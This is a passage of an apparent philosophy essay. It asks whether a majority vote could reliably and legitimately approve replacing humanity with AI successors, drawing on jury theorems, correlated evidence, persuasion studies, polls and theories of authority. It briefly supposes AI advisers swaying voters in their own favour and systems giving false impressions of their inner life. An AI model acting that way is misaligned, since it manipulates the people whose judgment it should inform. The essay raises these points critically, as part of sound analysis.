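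Shared evidence also limits how much the size of a victory can prove. In the earlier example with independent voters, a lead of 100 votes raised a sceptic's confidence that the successors are worth having from 10 per cent to about 86. In the shared-evidence example, the evidence is good four times as often as it misleads, so a large majority for the successors is four times as likely if they are worth having as if they are not. No lead can multiply the odds by more than four, so the sceptic's confidence should rise only to about 31 per cent. A bigger margin would not help, because the vote splits about 60 to 40 whether the majority is well informed or misled. Goodin and Estlund's proposal to infer voters' competence from the result has the same problem, because in this example their competence is 40 per cent rather than 60 one time in five.

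Dietrich and Spiekermann allow one possible exception. If every new voter brought separate new evidence, as when many doctors each run their own test on one patient, a growing group could approach certainty. Even then, something in the patient's body might spoil every test. A voter could try to gather private evidence on AI successors by talking to an advanced AI system, but millions of such conversations would be with copies of the same few systems. If a system gave a false impression of its inner life, it would give much the same impression to everyone.

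### What voters on AI successors would share

No one has encountered an AI successor, but a great many people have seen films about lethal computers, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in *The Terminator*. Film-makers need conflict, which gives them a reason to make artificial minds menacing regardless of what such minds would be like. A few films, such as *Her*, portray them sympathetically. Either way, the films that shape an electorate's picture of AI are far fewer than its voters.

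Few people shape the public discussion, too. Two of the best-known images are Faggella's flame passing to a new torch and Musk's remark about a biological bootloader. Such images carry assumptions about humanity's role in history. Someone who pictures humanity as a torch, for example, already partly accepts that it can be replaced. If a campaign relied on two or three of these images, millions of voters would reason from the same assumptions, and their judgments would be less independent.

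Companies influence voters more directly, because they design how AI presents itself. They choose a system's voice and name, and they can train it to deny having feelings or to talk about them warmly. Each of these decisions reaches every user at once. If a company makes one because it fears lawsuits or wants more sales, the impression voters get is not evidence about consciousness, although it will feel to them like first-hand experience.

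Voters would also ask AI systems for advice. An AI adviser is an outsider on most subjects, but in this referendum it would be closer to an interested party, since the question is whether systems like it, or their descendants, should take humanity's place. Its advice would be like a defendant's private briefing to jurors, which a court would not allow. This would be a problem even if the AI wanted nothing, because its maker may have a stake in the result and control over the advice.

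### How far AI systems can move opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Relative to that group, AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after about eight hours of coaching with the AI system that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift to Save the Children by about 7 pence, and AI raised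 it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the volume of information it provides. When the researchers limited AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

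Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. But a conversation on the eve of a referendum could still influence the vote, because its effect would only need to last until the next day.

People may not often have such conversations, however. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about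 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Since a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence of large effects outside studies, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks that turning persuasive skill into real influence may be hard.

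These findings are more reassuring about covert campaigns on economic policy than about a vote on AI itself. Voters would have an obvious reason to raise the subject with an AI system, and many would ask it directly whether its successors deserve to inherit the world. The quiet chatbot also argued against each participant's existing views, so it pushed some left and others right, whereas an AI adviser with a settled leaning on succession would push everybody the same way.

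How much advice affects a majority vote depends on which kind of conversation people have, as the two figures from that experiment illustrate. Suppose each voter would be right 55 per cent of the time without advice, and everyone receives the same advice, which is as likely to be wrong as right. If the advice shifts that rate by 1 point, to 56 or 54 per cent, a large electorate still reaches the right answer. If it shifts the rate by 21 points, to 76 or 34 per cent, the electorate is right only when the advice is, which is half the time. If voters start at 50.5 per cent, even a 1-point shift is enough for the advice to decide the result.

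The advice might not usually favour the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI systems argue either for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans, and found no consistent advantage for the truth. Instructing the systems to give only accurate information made them much worse at spreading false beliefs, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. Such safeguards would help less with questions about the worth of successors than with plain falsehoods, because there is no agreed list of facts to check the adviser against.

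Banning AI campaigning would not be enough to keep voters' judgments independent. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told an AI system to supply relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points, not detectably less than with a system told to persuade. Warning people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. An AI adviser designed only to inform voters about succession could therefore still shift their views in the same direction through its choice of facts.

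Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers of persuasive AI may gain power even if everyone has equal access to it, because they can decide which positions their models will produce arguments for. If both sides in the referendum used the same two or three models, a supplier's rule about what those models may output on machine consciousness would affect both campaigns.

### Whether AI advice makes people err together

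Voters may gain little from consulting several AI systems instead of one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the reasoning used for the electorate of 39, three such advisers are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

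Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between the errors in human forecasters' probability forecasts. Correlations between votes are not strictly comparable, but these figures suggest that the 0.026 in the worked example is too low. At a correlation of 0.1, a crowd of any size is worth no more than ten independent people.

AI advisers' correlated errors do no harm if people ignore the advice. Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no further than a shared movement towards the truth would explain. This is weak evidence that people don't absorb the models' errors, because the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured. The second set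 of forecasts also began in February 2023, when the technology was new, and the forecasters were skilled and outperformed all three models.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with one of six AI models, none of which had instructions to persuade. The models changed opinions in very similar ways, so switching provider would probably not much change a model's influence on a voter. But opinions did not converge. Their spread rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, although the difference from a control group was not statistically significant. In earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, where people studied balanced materials and talked with each other, the spread fell by 0.13.

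The spread of voters' opinions doesn't show whether AI advice leaves their judgments independent. If an adviser moves every voter half a point in the same direction, their opinions stay as far apart as before, but they have all acquired the same error. People can also converge because they have all found the truth. To test independence, researchers would need to ask questions with known answers and check whether people who use the same adviser get the same ones wrong. Hewitt and colleagues could not do that with policy proposals. They did find that the models tended to move people in the same direction as the deliberative polls had, which is mildly encouraging about the quality of the influence.

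*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that small nudges, such as a selective presentation of facts, can compound into a large influence. The eight-week experiment gives some reason to doubt this for economic policy, where people already have opinions and other sources of information. Most people have neither on AI succession, so nudges might have more effect there, though nobody appears to have tested this.

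An adviser can also make a majority vote less accurate while making each voter more accurate. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that when many decision-makers converge on one algorithm, their collective decisions can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than they are. For example, if 101 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the answer of an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority is now right only 70 per cent of the time.

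An AI adviser that was right 99 per cent of the time would be worth following, and if every voter followed it, the majority would be right just as often. But the voters would add nothing to the adviser's answer. The argument for trusting the majority would then be an argument for trusting the AI, which would be a strange way to defend a democratic vote on whether AI should take over.

Voters may not notice that their sources overlap. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as if they were independent. They also calculate that twenty independent advisers, each right 90 per cent of the time, will have at least two on each side about 61 per cent of the time. If twenty AI systems keep agreeing on hard questions, they probably share errors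 as well as insights.

If voters in a referendum judged a hard question independently and were each right 60 per cent of the time, they would split about 60 to 40. A result of 95 to 5 would mean either that the question was much easier than it looked or that a common influence had swayed nearly everyone. People should therefore look for such an influence before they accept a landslide vote on whether AI successors would be worth having.

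### How much correlation a majority can bear

Epistemic democrats can fairly reply that no real electorate is fully independent and that majorities can be reliable despite some correlation. If voters are right 70 per cent of the time on average, but their competence varies between 60 and 80 per cent with the quality of the evidence, their votes have a correlation of about 0.05, twice that in the earlier example. A large electorate of such voters is still almost always right, because each voter is more likely to be right than wrong even when the evidence is poor.

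Pivato's theorem requires the average correlation between voters to fade as the population grows, which also allows for some kinds of influence. Suppose each of a million voters is strongly correlated, at 0.5, with only 150 friends and relatives. The average correlation over all pairs is below 0.0001, and the electorate is still worth about 13,000 independent voters. Influence among friends and relatives is therefore not much of a threat. A national broadcaster or a popular AI system is different, because its audience grows with the population, so the average correlation need not fade.

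So the reply succeeds where voters' chances of being right are well above one half or where influences are local. A vote on AI successors seems unlikely to meet either condition. The evidence is thin, the common causes affect nearly everyone, and the biases discussed in the next section may leave voters' chances of being right barely above one half, or below it.

### What deliberation costs and what it adds

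Discussion before a vote makes voters less independent, because people who have talked share more of their sources, but it also gives each person more information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as moving diversity from between people to within each person. For example, an engineer and a philosopher who talk will both know something about the philosophy and about what the machines can do. The entry adds that sharing sources leaves voters independent given those sources, so it does not violate the assumption behind the revised theorem.

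In the electorate with a ceiling of 80 per cent, deliberation might expose some bad evidence, raising the probability that the shared evidence is good to 0.9, and also make people respond more strongly to whatever evidence they have. Suppose they are then right 75 per cent of the time when the evidence is good and 25 per cent when it misleads. The correlation between voters roughly quadruples, from 0.026 to 0.107, but the ceiling rises to 90 per cent, so a democrat should welcome the change.

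Deliberation can also make a large electorate less reliable even as average competence rises. Suppose that a persuasive but unreliable speaker dominates the discussion. With probability 0.7 the speaker is right and each voter is right 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise each voter is right only 10 per cent of the time. Average competence has risen from 56 to 66 per cent, so anyone who tested voters one at a time would conclude that the debate had helped. But the ceiling on the large electorate's reliability has fallen from 80 to 70 per cent.

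Dividing people into separate groups can reduce this danger by keeping one loud voice from reaching everybody. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported, in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, that people who first debated general-knowledge questions in separate groups of five did better than a much larger crowd answering alone. But those questions had answers that somebody in a group might know or be able to work out. A citizens' assembly can pool only what its members know about AI successors.

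The groups must also start with different views. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), deliberation among three copies of one AI model did not improve on the average of their separate answers. People who had all prepared by asking the same AI system would be less uniform than those copies, but they would have less to teach each other than people who had prepared in different ways. Organisers could ask participants to write down their own views before consulting any AI system.

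### Separate electorates at different times

If common causes limit how reliable one referendum can be, voters could try to vary those causes. Several countries could hold referendums years apart, so that different films, politicians and AI systems influenced each electorate. If what misled one electorate was independent of what misled the others, a majority of their verdicts would be much more reliable than any single verdict. If nine electorates each reached a ceiling of 80 per cent reliability, the majority verdict would then be right about 98 per cent of the time.

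This is the best of the three replies because it addresses the dependence itself, but it works only to the extent that the causes of error differ between electorates. Suppose half of each electorate's 20 per cent risk of error comes from something worldwide, such as a feature of every leading AI model that makes it seem conscious when it is not. All nine electorates will then be wrong together 10 per cent of the time, and their combined verdict will be right slightly less than 90 per cent of the time. Adding more countries will never raise that figure above 90 per cent. A large worldwide component is likely, because a few companies supply AI systems to much of the world and those systems seem to err and persuade in similar ways.

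Comparing votes from different times might separate the causes of agreement better than comparing votes from different countries. Voters thirty years apart would have grown up with different stories and used different machines, and the later ones would have more evidence. But each published result becomes part of the evidence for the next vote, so repeated agreement may partly be imitation. If AI systems spread through schools, news and friendships in the meantime, later voters would also have learned more of their beliefs about AI from AI. Votes taken before that happened would give the cleanest comparison, but those voters would know the least about the successors they were judging.

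## Whether voters would be right more often than wrong

Suppose ten million people judge independently whether certain AI successors would be worth having, and 70 per cent say no. By Goodin and Estlund's method of inferring competence from the result, this count could mean either that the average voter is right about 70 per cent of the time and the majority is correct, or that the average voter is right about 30 per cent of the time and the majority is mistaken.

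Goodin and Estlund consider breaking the tie with a principle of charity, under which we should assume that other people are more likely to be right than wrong unless we have a special reason for doubt. Someone who thinks 70 per cent competence is four times as likely as 30 per cent, and who has no prior view about the successors, should then be 80 per cent confident that the majority is right. But they were already 80 per cent confident in the voters before the vote. If they had also begun 80 per cent sure that the successors would be worth having, a majority vote against them would only lower that to 50 per cent. Interpreting the vote requires a level of trust in the voters that the vote itself cannot establish, so the evidence for their competence has to come from somewhere else.

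### A test for bias that needs a second group

Goodin and Estlund offer one way to detect a bad majority. They imagine an electorate that is 90 per cent white and 10 per cent black, which splits 90 to 10 on a racially charged issue. The voters might be 90 per cent accurate, but they might also be voting by race, and a district-by-district breakdown would help to tell which. When voters may be biased, a bigger majority can be more suspicious than a smaller one. Their other example is the Senate's vote of 98 per cent to 2 for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which authorised American force in Vietnam. Goodin and Estlund think the senators were all relying on President Johnson's fabrications.

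Only humans would vote on AI successors. Analysts can look for racial bias by comparing the votes of black and white districts, but they would have no non-human district to compare with the human ones. If the vote were not unanimous, that would show that loyalty to the species had not decided every ballot. But if loyalty made every voter 20 percentage points less likely to say yes, no breakdown of the results would reveal it.

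Researchers could vary the question instead of the voters. They could ask half of a sample how good it would be for the successors to exist in a distant galaxy, where they would never meet humans, and ask the other half about the same beings living on Earth after humanity. If people rated the successors' lives much lower in the second case, self-interest or loyalty would be the likely cause, since the lives are the same. The question would have to be only about the value of those lives, because otherwise people might give lower ratings out of a reasonable belief that replacing humanity would violate human rights.

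### What surveys have found about AI minds

No published survey appears to have asked directly whether it would be acceptable for better or happier AIs to replace humanity. The closest is the physicist Max Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017), an online questionnaire that accompanied one of his books. It asked who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and which of twelve futures people preferred. The first 14,866 respondents chose to take part, so their answers are a poor guide to public opinion.

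A newer poll, described in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), comes closer to the public's view. The firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies regard as success. Of the respondents, 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. If everyone who did not oppose legal rights supported them, Goodin and Estlund's reasoning implies that the average respondent is right about this either 72 or 28 per cent of the time, and a successionist can accept the poll's results and still hold that the correct figure is 28 per cent.

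It is also doubtful that these people were judging worth. Someone might oppose legal rights for AI because they think it feels nothing, or because they expect companies to exploit the rights. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of leading with one finding from an earlier survey, that 69 per cent thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. The same survey found Americans almost evenly split, with 44 per cent optimistic about AI and 41 per cent pessimistic.

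The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey asks about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 38 per cent of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in late 2024, although the 2024 paper gives the 2023 figure as 69 per cent. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a 2025 wave of the survey but gives no results.

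People can consistently support both a ban on creating AI minds and legal rights for any that exist. Someone who thinks a machine's suffering would matter might, for that reason, want to stop companies from building machines that can suffer. A large vote against creating AI minds could therefore include many people who think such minds would matter morally, as well as many who think they would be worthless.

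The majority view on this subject can also reverse from one survey to another. In May 2024 Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked American adults whether governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience. 31 per cent agreed and 41 per cent disagreed, so among people who took a side, 57 per cent opposed a ban. Six months later, 66 per cent of the AIMS sample supported one. Part of the gap comes from who took part, since Dreksler and colleagues recruited through the online platform Prolific, and support fell to 57 per cent when Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to a Prolific sample. The rest probably comes from the wording, answer options and surrounding questions. If there is a correct answer about whether to ban such systems, and it did not change in those six months, one of the two majorities was wrong.

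Polls on superintelligence mostly measure fear of losing control. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 per cent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) lists "replacement" and "extinction" among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, but its finding fits the other polls. None of these respondents had to consider whether AI successors might have wonderful lives.

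### How a reminder changes judgments about extinction

Experiments on attitudes to human extinction give a better idea of how steady such judgments are. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants were given a thought experiment by Derek Parfit and ranked three outcomes from best to worst. Most put no catastrophe first, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people second, and one that kills everyone last. Those who did were then asked which step was worse, from no deaths to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to 100. Anyone who chose the second step was taken to find extinction "uniquely bad", since the extra harm must lie mainly in the loss of humanity's future.

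Different participants read different versions of the scenario. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain version | 23 | 19 |
| The victims are zebras | 44 | 35 |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50 | 39 |
| Survivors would go on to have a very long and wonderful future | 77 | 67 |

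The version with the wonderful future added a fact, and losing a wonderful future is worse than losing an ordinary one, so its large effect is not a sign that participants were incompetent. But the reminder only drew attention to something they could have worked out for themselves, that extinction would end humanity's future and the lesser catastrophe would not necessarily do so.

If one step really is worse than the other, a reminder cannot change which one it is. Yet among the British participants, the reminder raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 50 out of 213 to 97 out of 193. It therefore raised the share who were right from 23 to 50 per cent if extinction is uniquely bad, and lowered it from 77 to 50 per cent if it isn't. Most of the American participants still chose the first step after reading the reminder, but about a fifth of their answers depended on it.

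An epistemic democrat could say that the reminder worked because people respond to reasons, and that a good campaign would give them all the relevant ones. The study gives this some support. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so the people who needed no reminder may have thought harder. But a campaign would contain many opposing reminders, with one side asking voters to picture trillions of joyful minds and the other asking them to picture the last human child. If a sentence or two can change a quarter of the answers, the result could depend on which picture reached more people, or on which facts a chatbot put first.

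Schubert and colleagues also asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely"), the average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint. The argument that humanity should make room for vast numbers of happy machines depends on something like a firm yes, but the public seems to have no firm view either way.

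Most voters also have not thought much about AI as a political issue. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Answers people give before thinking about a question are poor evidence of how well they would judge it after a long campaign, when they could do much better than the surveys suggest, or worse.

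### Expertise in AI and expertise on worth

AI researchers, who might be consulted if ordinary voters are unreliable, did not differ significantly from the public overall in their forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and to 825 members of the public. The median researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, 25 per cent that one would by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent. The public also thought it likelier that AI would never have experiences.

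This agreement does not show that the public is as well informed as the researchers. Both groups may have been guessing, and both gave a median chance of only 60 per cent that anyone could tell if an AI system had experiences. The survey also predates two and a half years of rapid progress, and only about 6 per cent of the invited researchers took part.

The groups differed much more over what to do. Among the public, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, and 31 per cent disagreed. Among researchers, 17 per cent agreed and 59 per cent disagreed. This is roughly Goodin and Estlund's comparison, with occupation in place of race. The groups' forecasts were so similar that different beliefs about when such systems will arrive are unlikely to explain the split. Researchers may know more about the risks, or they may be reluctant to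 condemn a project close to their own work, and the results are consistent with either explanation.

Knowing how a system works also doesn't make someone a good judge of its worth. A pig breeder knows far more than most people about how pigs grow and how to change them, but has no special authority on whether a pig's life in a crate is worth living. The breeder also has a financial reason to think that it is. Dreksler and colleagues warn that AI researchers may understand mental capacities differently from people who study the mind, and recommend surveying philosophers and neuroscientists.

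Experts also disagree. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey that asked experts about digital minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. Respondents were split on whether such minds' lives would be good overall, and they may not have been typical of the field.

Knowing more about AI doesn't consistently make people more or less cautious, either. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans who knew more about AI were more likely to regard its risks as good reasons not to develop it, whereas the AI researchers Dreksler surveyed were less cautious than the public. People also overestimate what they know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59 per cent of Americans say they understand the basics of how AI works. When researchers had people judge the accuracy of twelve statements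 about AI, they found a gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew.

### Biases against and for the successors

Humans have a reason to underrate beings that would replace them. Admitting that the successors' lives would be better than ours might seem to weaken the case for keeping our position, and people tend to overlook truths that go against their interests. Loyalty to our species can have the same effect without any selfishness. A grandmother who will die long before the successors arrive may still rate them low because she is on her grandchildren's side.

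But people can also credit machines with feelings they lack. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including descriptions of joy and pain, so it can produce moving descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any. If a conscious system would describe happiness convincingly 90 per cent of the time and an unconscious one 80 per cent, a listener who was 10 per cent confident that a system was conscious should be only about 11 per cent confident after hearing a convincing description, but many listeners will become much more confident than that.

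By late 2024, 17 per cent of the representative AIMS sample thought that sentient AI already existed, and another 38 per cent were not sure. According to *AI rights will divide us*, people give an AI more moral consideration when it looks human and seems to have experiences. Its abilities may influence them too. Most of the public in Dreksler's survey thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Among the AI researchers, there was no such majority for any ability on the list. As AI systems take on more of this work, people who hold the public's view will have to abandon it or conclude that the systems have subjective experience.

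Some voters might overestimate the successors' capacity for feeling, fear them for it, and vote against them. In the same survey, 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

Party loyalty is another source of error. Rutgers reports that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans trusted AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44 and 56 per cent respectively, while overall trust stayed at about 46 per cent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this had risen from 42 to 61 per cent since 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed. Both sides had access to the same news about AI, so political allegiance probably shaped how they interpreted it.

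Errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a simple model shows how far. Let a be the share of voters who would approve of the successors whatever they were like, and b the share who would reject them whatever they were like. The rest judge the case on its merits, and each of them is right with probability q. A large majority will be right about worthy and unworthy successors alike only if

|a − b| < (1 − a − b)(2q − 1)

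The left side is the net bias, and the right side is the lead that the fair-minded voters give to the correct answer. If 10 per cent always approve, 20 per cent always reject and the rest are right 60 per cent of the time, the net bias is 10 points and the lead is 14. Worthy successors then get 52 per cent of the vote, and unworthy ones get 38. If instead 5 per cent always approve and 25 per cent always reject, the net bias is 20 points and the lead is still 14. Worthy successors now get only 47 per cent, so the majority rejects worthy and unworthy successors alike.

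At present the bias against successors is probably the larger of the two. Every voter is human, but only a minority think any machine feels anything. That could change within a generation if many people grow up with AI friends and tutors they believe are conscious. An electorate might then go from rejecting every kind of successor to accepting almost any. In between, there might be a period when the biases roughly balanced and the verdict could be trusted, but nobody could identify that period from the votes.

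### The record of majorities on moral status

Electorates have often had to judge the standing of beings outside their own group. In February 1861 a Texas convention declared slavery "mutually beneficial to both bond and free", and three weeks later the state's voters, all of them white men, approved the convention's decision to secede by about three to one. In 1959 Swiss men voted on whether women should be able to vote in national elections, and 67 per cent said no. No women could vote, so nobody could compare their votes with the men's, and an all-human vote on AI successors would have the same defect. In 2022 about three quarters of voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt voted against giving other primates a right to life and to physical and mental integrity.

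In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that nearly every past society did something terrible that most of its members thought acceptable, so ours probably does too. He adds that a society can go badly wrong in many different ways and must avoid all of them. If it faced fifteen independent moral questions and had a 95 per cent chance of being right about each, it would have only a 46 per cent chance of being right about them all. The victims are usually people outside the group making the decision, which suggests that humans are likely to underrate artificial minds.

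Epistemic democrats can reply that democracies corrected some of these errors. The share of Swiss men voting for women's suffrage rose from 33 per cent in 1959 to 66 per cent in 1971, so if women were entitled to the vote all along, the electorate's competence on this question doubled in twelve years. People have also voted to protect animals. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, even though they could expect it to raise prices. And anyone who calls the earlier votes mistakes is relying on present-day moral judgment, so they cannot assume that people today are hopeless judges.

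This reply is good evidence that electorates can learn, but Condorcet's theorem applies only if voters are already competent when they vote. Majorities also did not make all the corrections. Ending American slavery took a civil war, and in 1990 a Swiss federal court ordered the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden to let women vote in cantonal matters after its men had again refused. Where opinion did change, the excluded people had usually helped to change it. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, could disprove the common opinion of him by speaking to an audience. AI successors cannot do this because they do not yet exist, and if a present-day AI system gave a speech as good as one of his, listeners would still not know whether the system was conscious.

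The record also looks more one-sided than it is, because we mostly remember the beings whom people wrongly excluded. People have wrongly included beings too, as when Aztec priests killed captives to sustain gods who did not exist. No electorate voted for those sacrifices, but they show that believing in minds that don't exist can be as deadly as ignoring ones that do. Humanity would repeat that mistake on a larger scale if it gave up its place to machines that felt nothing.

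Voters would also give up much more by approving their own replacement than they did by extending the vote. Swiss men who enfranchised women kept their own votes and lives. Self-interest should therefore distort voters' judgment about succession more than it distorted the men's. A wrong approval would also be harder to correct. A later electorate could reverse a wrong rejection and build the successors, as Swiss men reversed themselves on women's suffrage, but if replacement followed an approval, there might be no human electorate left to hold a second vote.

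## Whether being probably right gives a majority authority

Suppose the voters' biases balance out, and a large majority correctly concludes that the world would be better with the AI successors in humanity's place. According to the last step of the epistemic argument, this verdict should bind everyone, including those who voted against it. But the majority can bind them only if it has authority, meaning a standing to decide that gives others a duty to accept the decision. Someone can be right without having authority. For example, a neighbour who knows how to prune your apple tree has no right to prune it without your permission.

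### Estlund on experts and bosses

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2009) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better therefore have a right to rule. He grants that some people judge politics better than others. But even a surgeon's expertise does not replace the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government's rule.

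Suppose that one religion is true and that its teachings settle how people should treat machines. If knowledge conferred authority, its believers could rule over everyone who honestly doubted it. Estlund thinks the doubters could fairly object, even though they would be wrong about the religion. He therefore holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Many false views qualify, but the belief that one's own race should rule the others does not, so objections that depend on it carry no moral weight.

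Accuracy still matters on this account. A coin toss treats everyone equally and costs less than an election, but few people would feel bound by laws that a government chose that way. Estlund infers that people expect voting to involve at least some intelligence. His own view, epistemic proceduralism, is that democratic decisions have authority because the procedure that produces them is better than chance at getting the right answer, and is the best at this among the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept. He models this on the criminal trial. If a jury acquits a guilty man, a vigilante who knows the truth still may not punish him. Within limits, the verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make trials tend to reach the right verdict.

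Estlund's view would give a vote on AI successors authority over some policies. He thinks there are fatal obstacles to applying Condorcet's theorem to democracy, but his view requires only modest accuracy. A referendum could oblige dissenters to help pay for research on successors, or oblige developers to stop building them, even if the voters were only slightly better than chance and got this question wrong.

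Replacement is a harder case. Estlund derives the duty to obey from what he calls normative consent, which means that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, you are bound by it even if you refuse. For example, it would be wrong to refuse to accept any system of criminal trials. But Estlund does not claim that normative consent works for coercion or other invasive acts, and killing people or removing them from their homes to make room for machines would be extremely invasive. It also does not seem wrong to refuse to take part in a procedure that might end with your own removal.

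A dissenter could also deny that the procedure is accurate enough. Estlund's view allows a majority to override an objection to the result alone, such as the complaint that machines have no souls. But doubting that voters can judge machine minds better than chance is an objection to the basis of the procedure's authority. The survey evidence makes that doubt reasonable, so it probably qualifies as an objection under Estlund's view.

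Such objectors can oppose replacement without claiming that humans may rule over other minds. Ruth, the islander whom a couple wanted to replace with a happier child, did not think she was superior to the child and only wanted to stay where she was. A successionist might try to disqualify objectors as speciesists, which is what Larry Page called Musk. But even if loyalty to humans is like racism, that would discount only the objections that depend on it.

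### Raz on acting for the reasons one already has

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is more favorable to the epistemic democrat because it justifies authority as a way of helping people act on reasons they already have. For example, drivers have reasons to travel both safely and quickly, and they may balance the two better by obeying a speed limit than by working out the right speed for every stretch of road.

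Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that an authority must meet. People must act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. The authority must base its directives on those reasons. And acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself, which Raz calls the independence condition. For example, a niece should choose her own husband even if a perceptive aunt might choose a better one.

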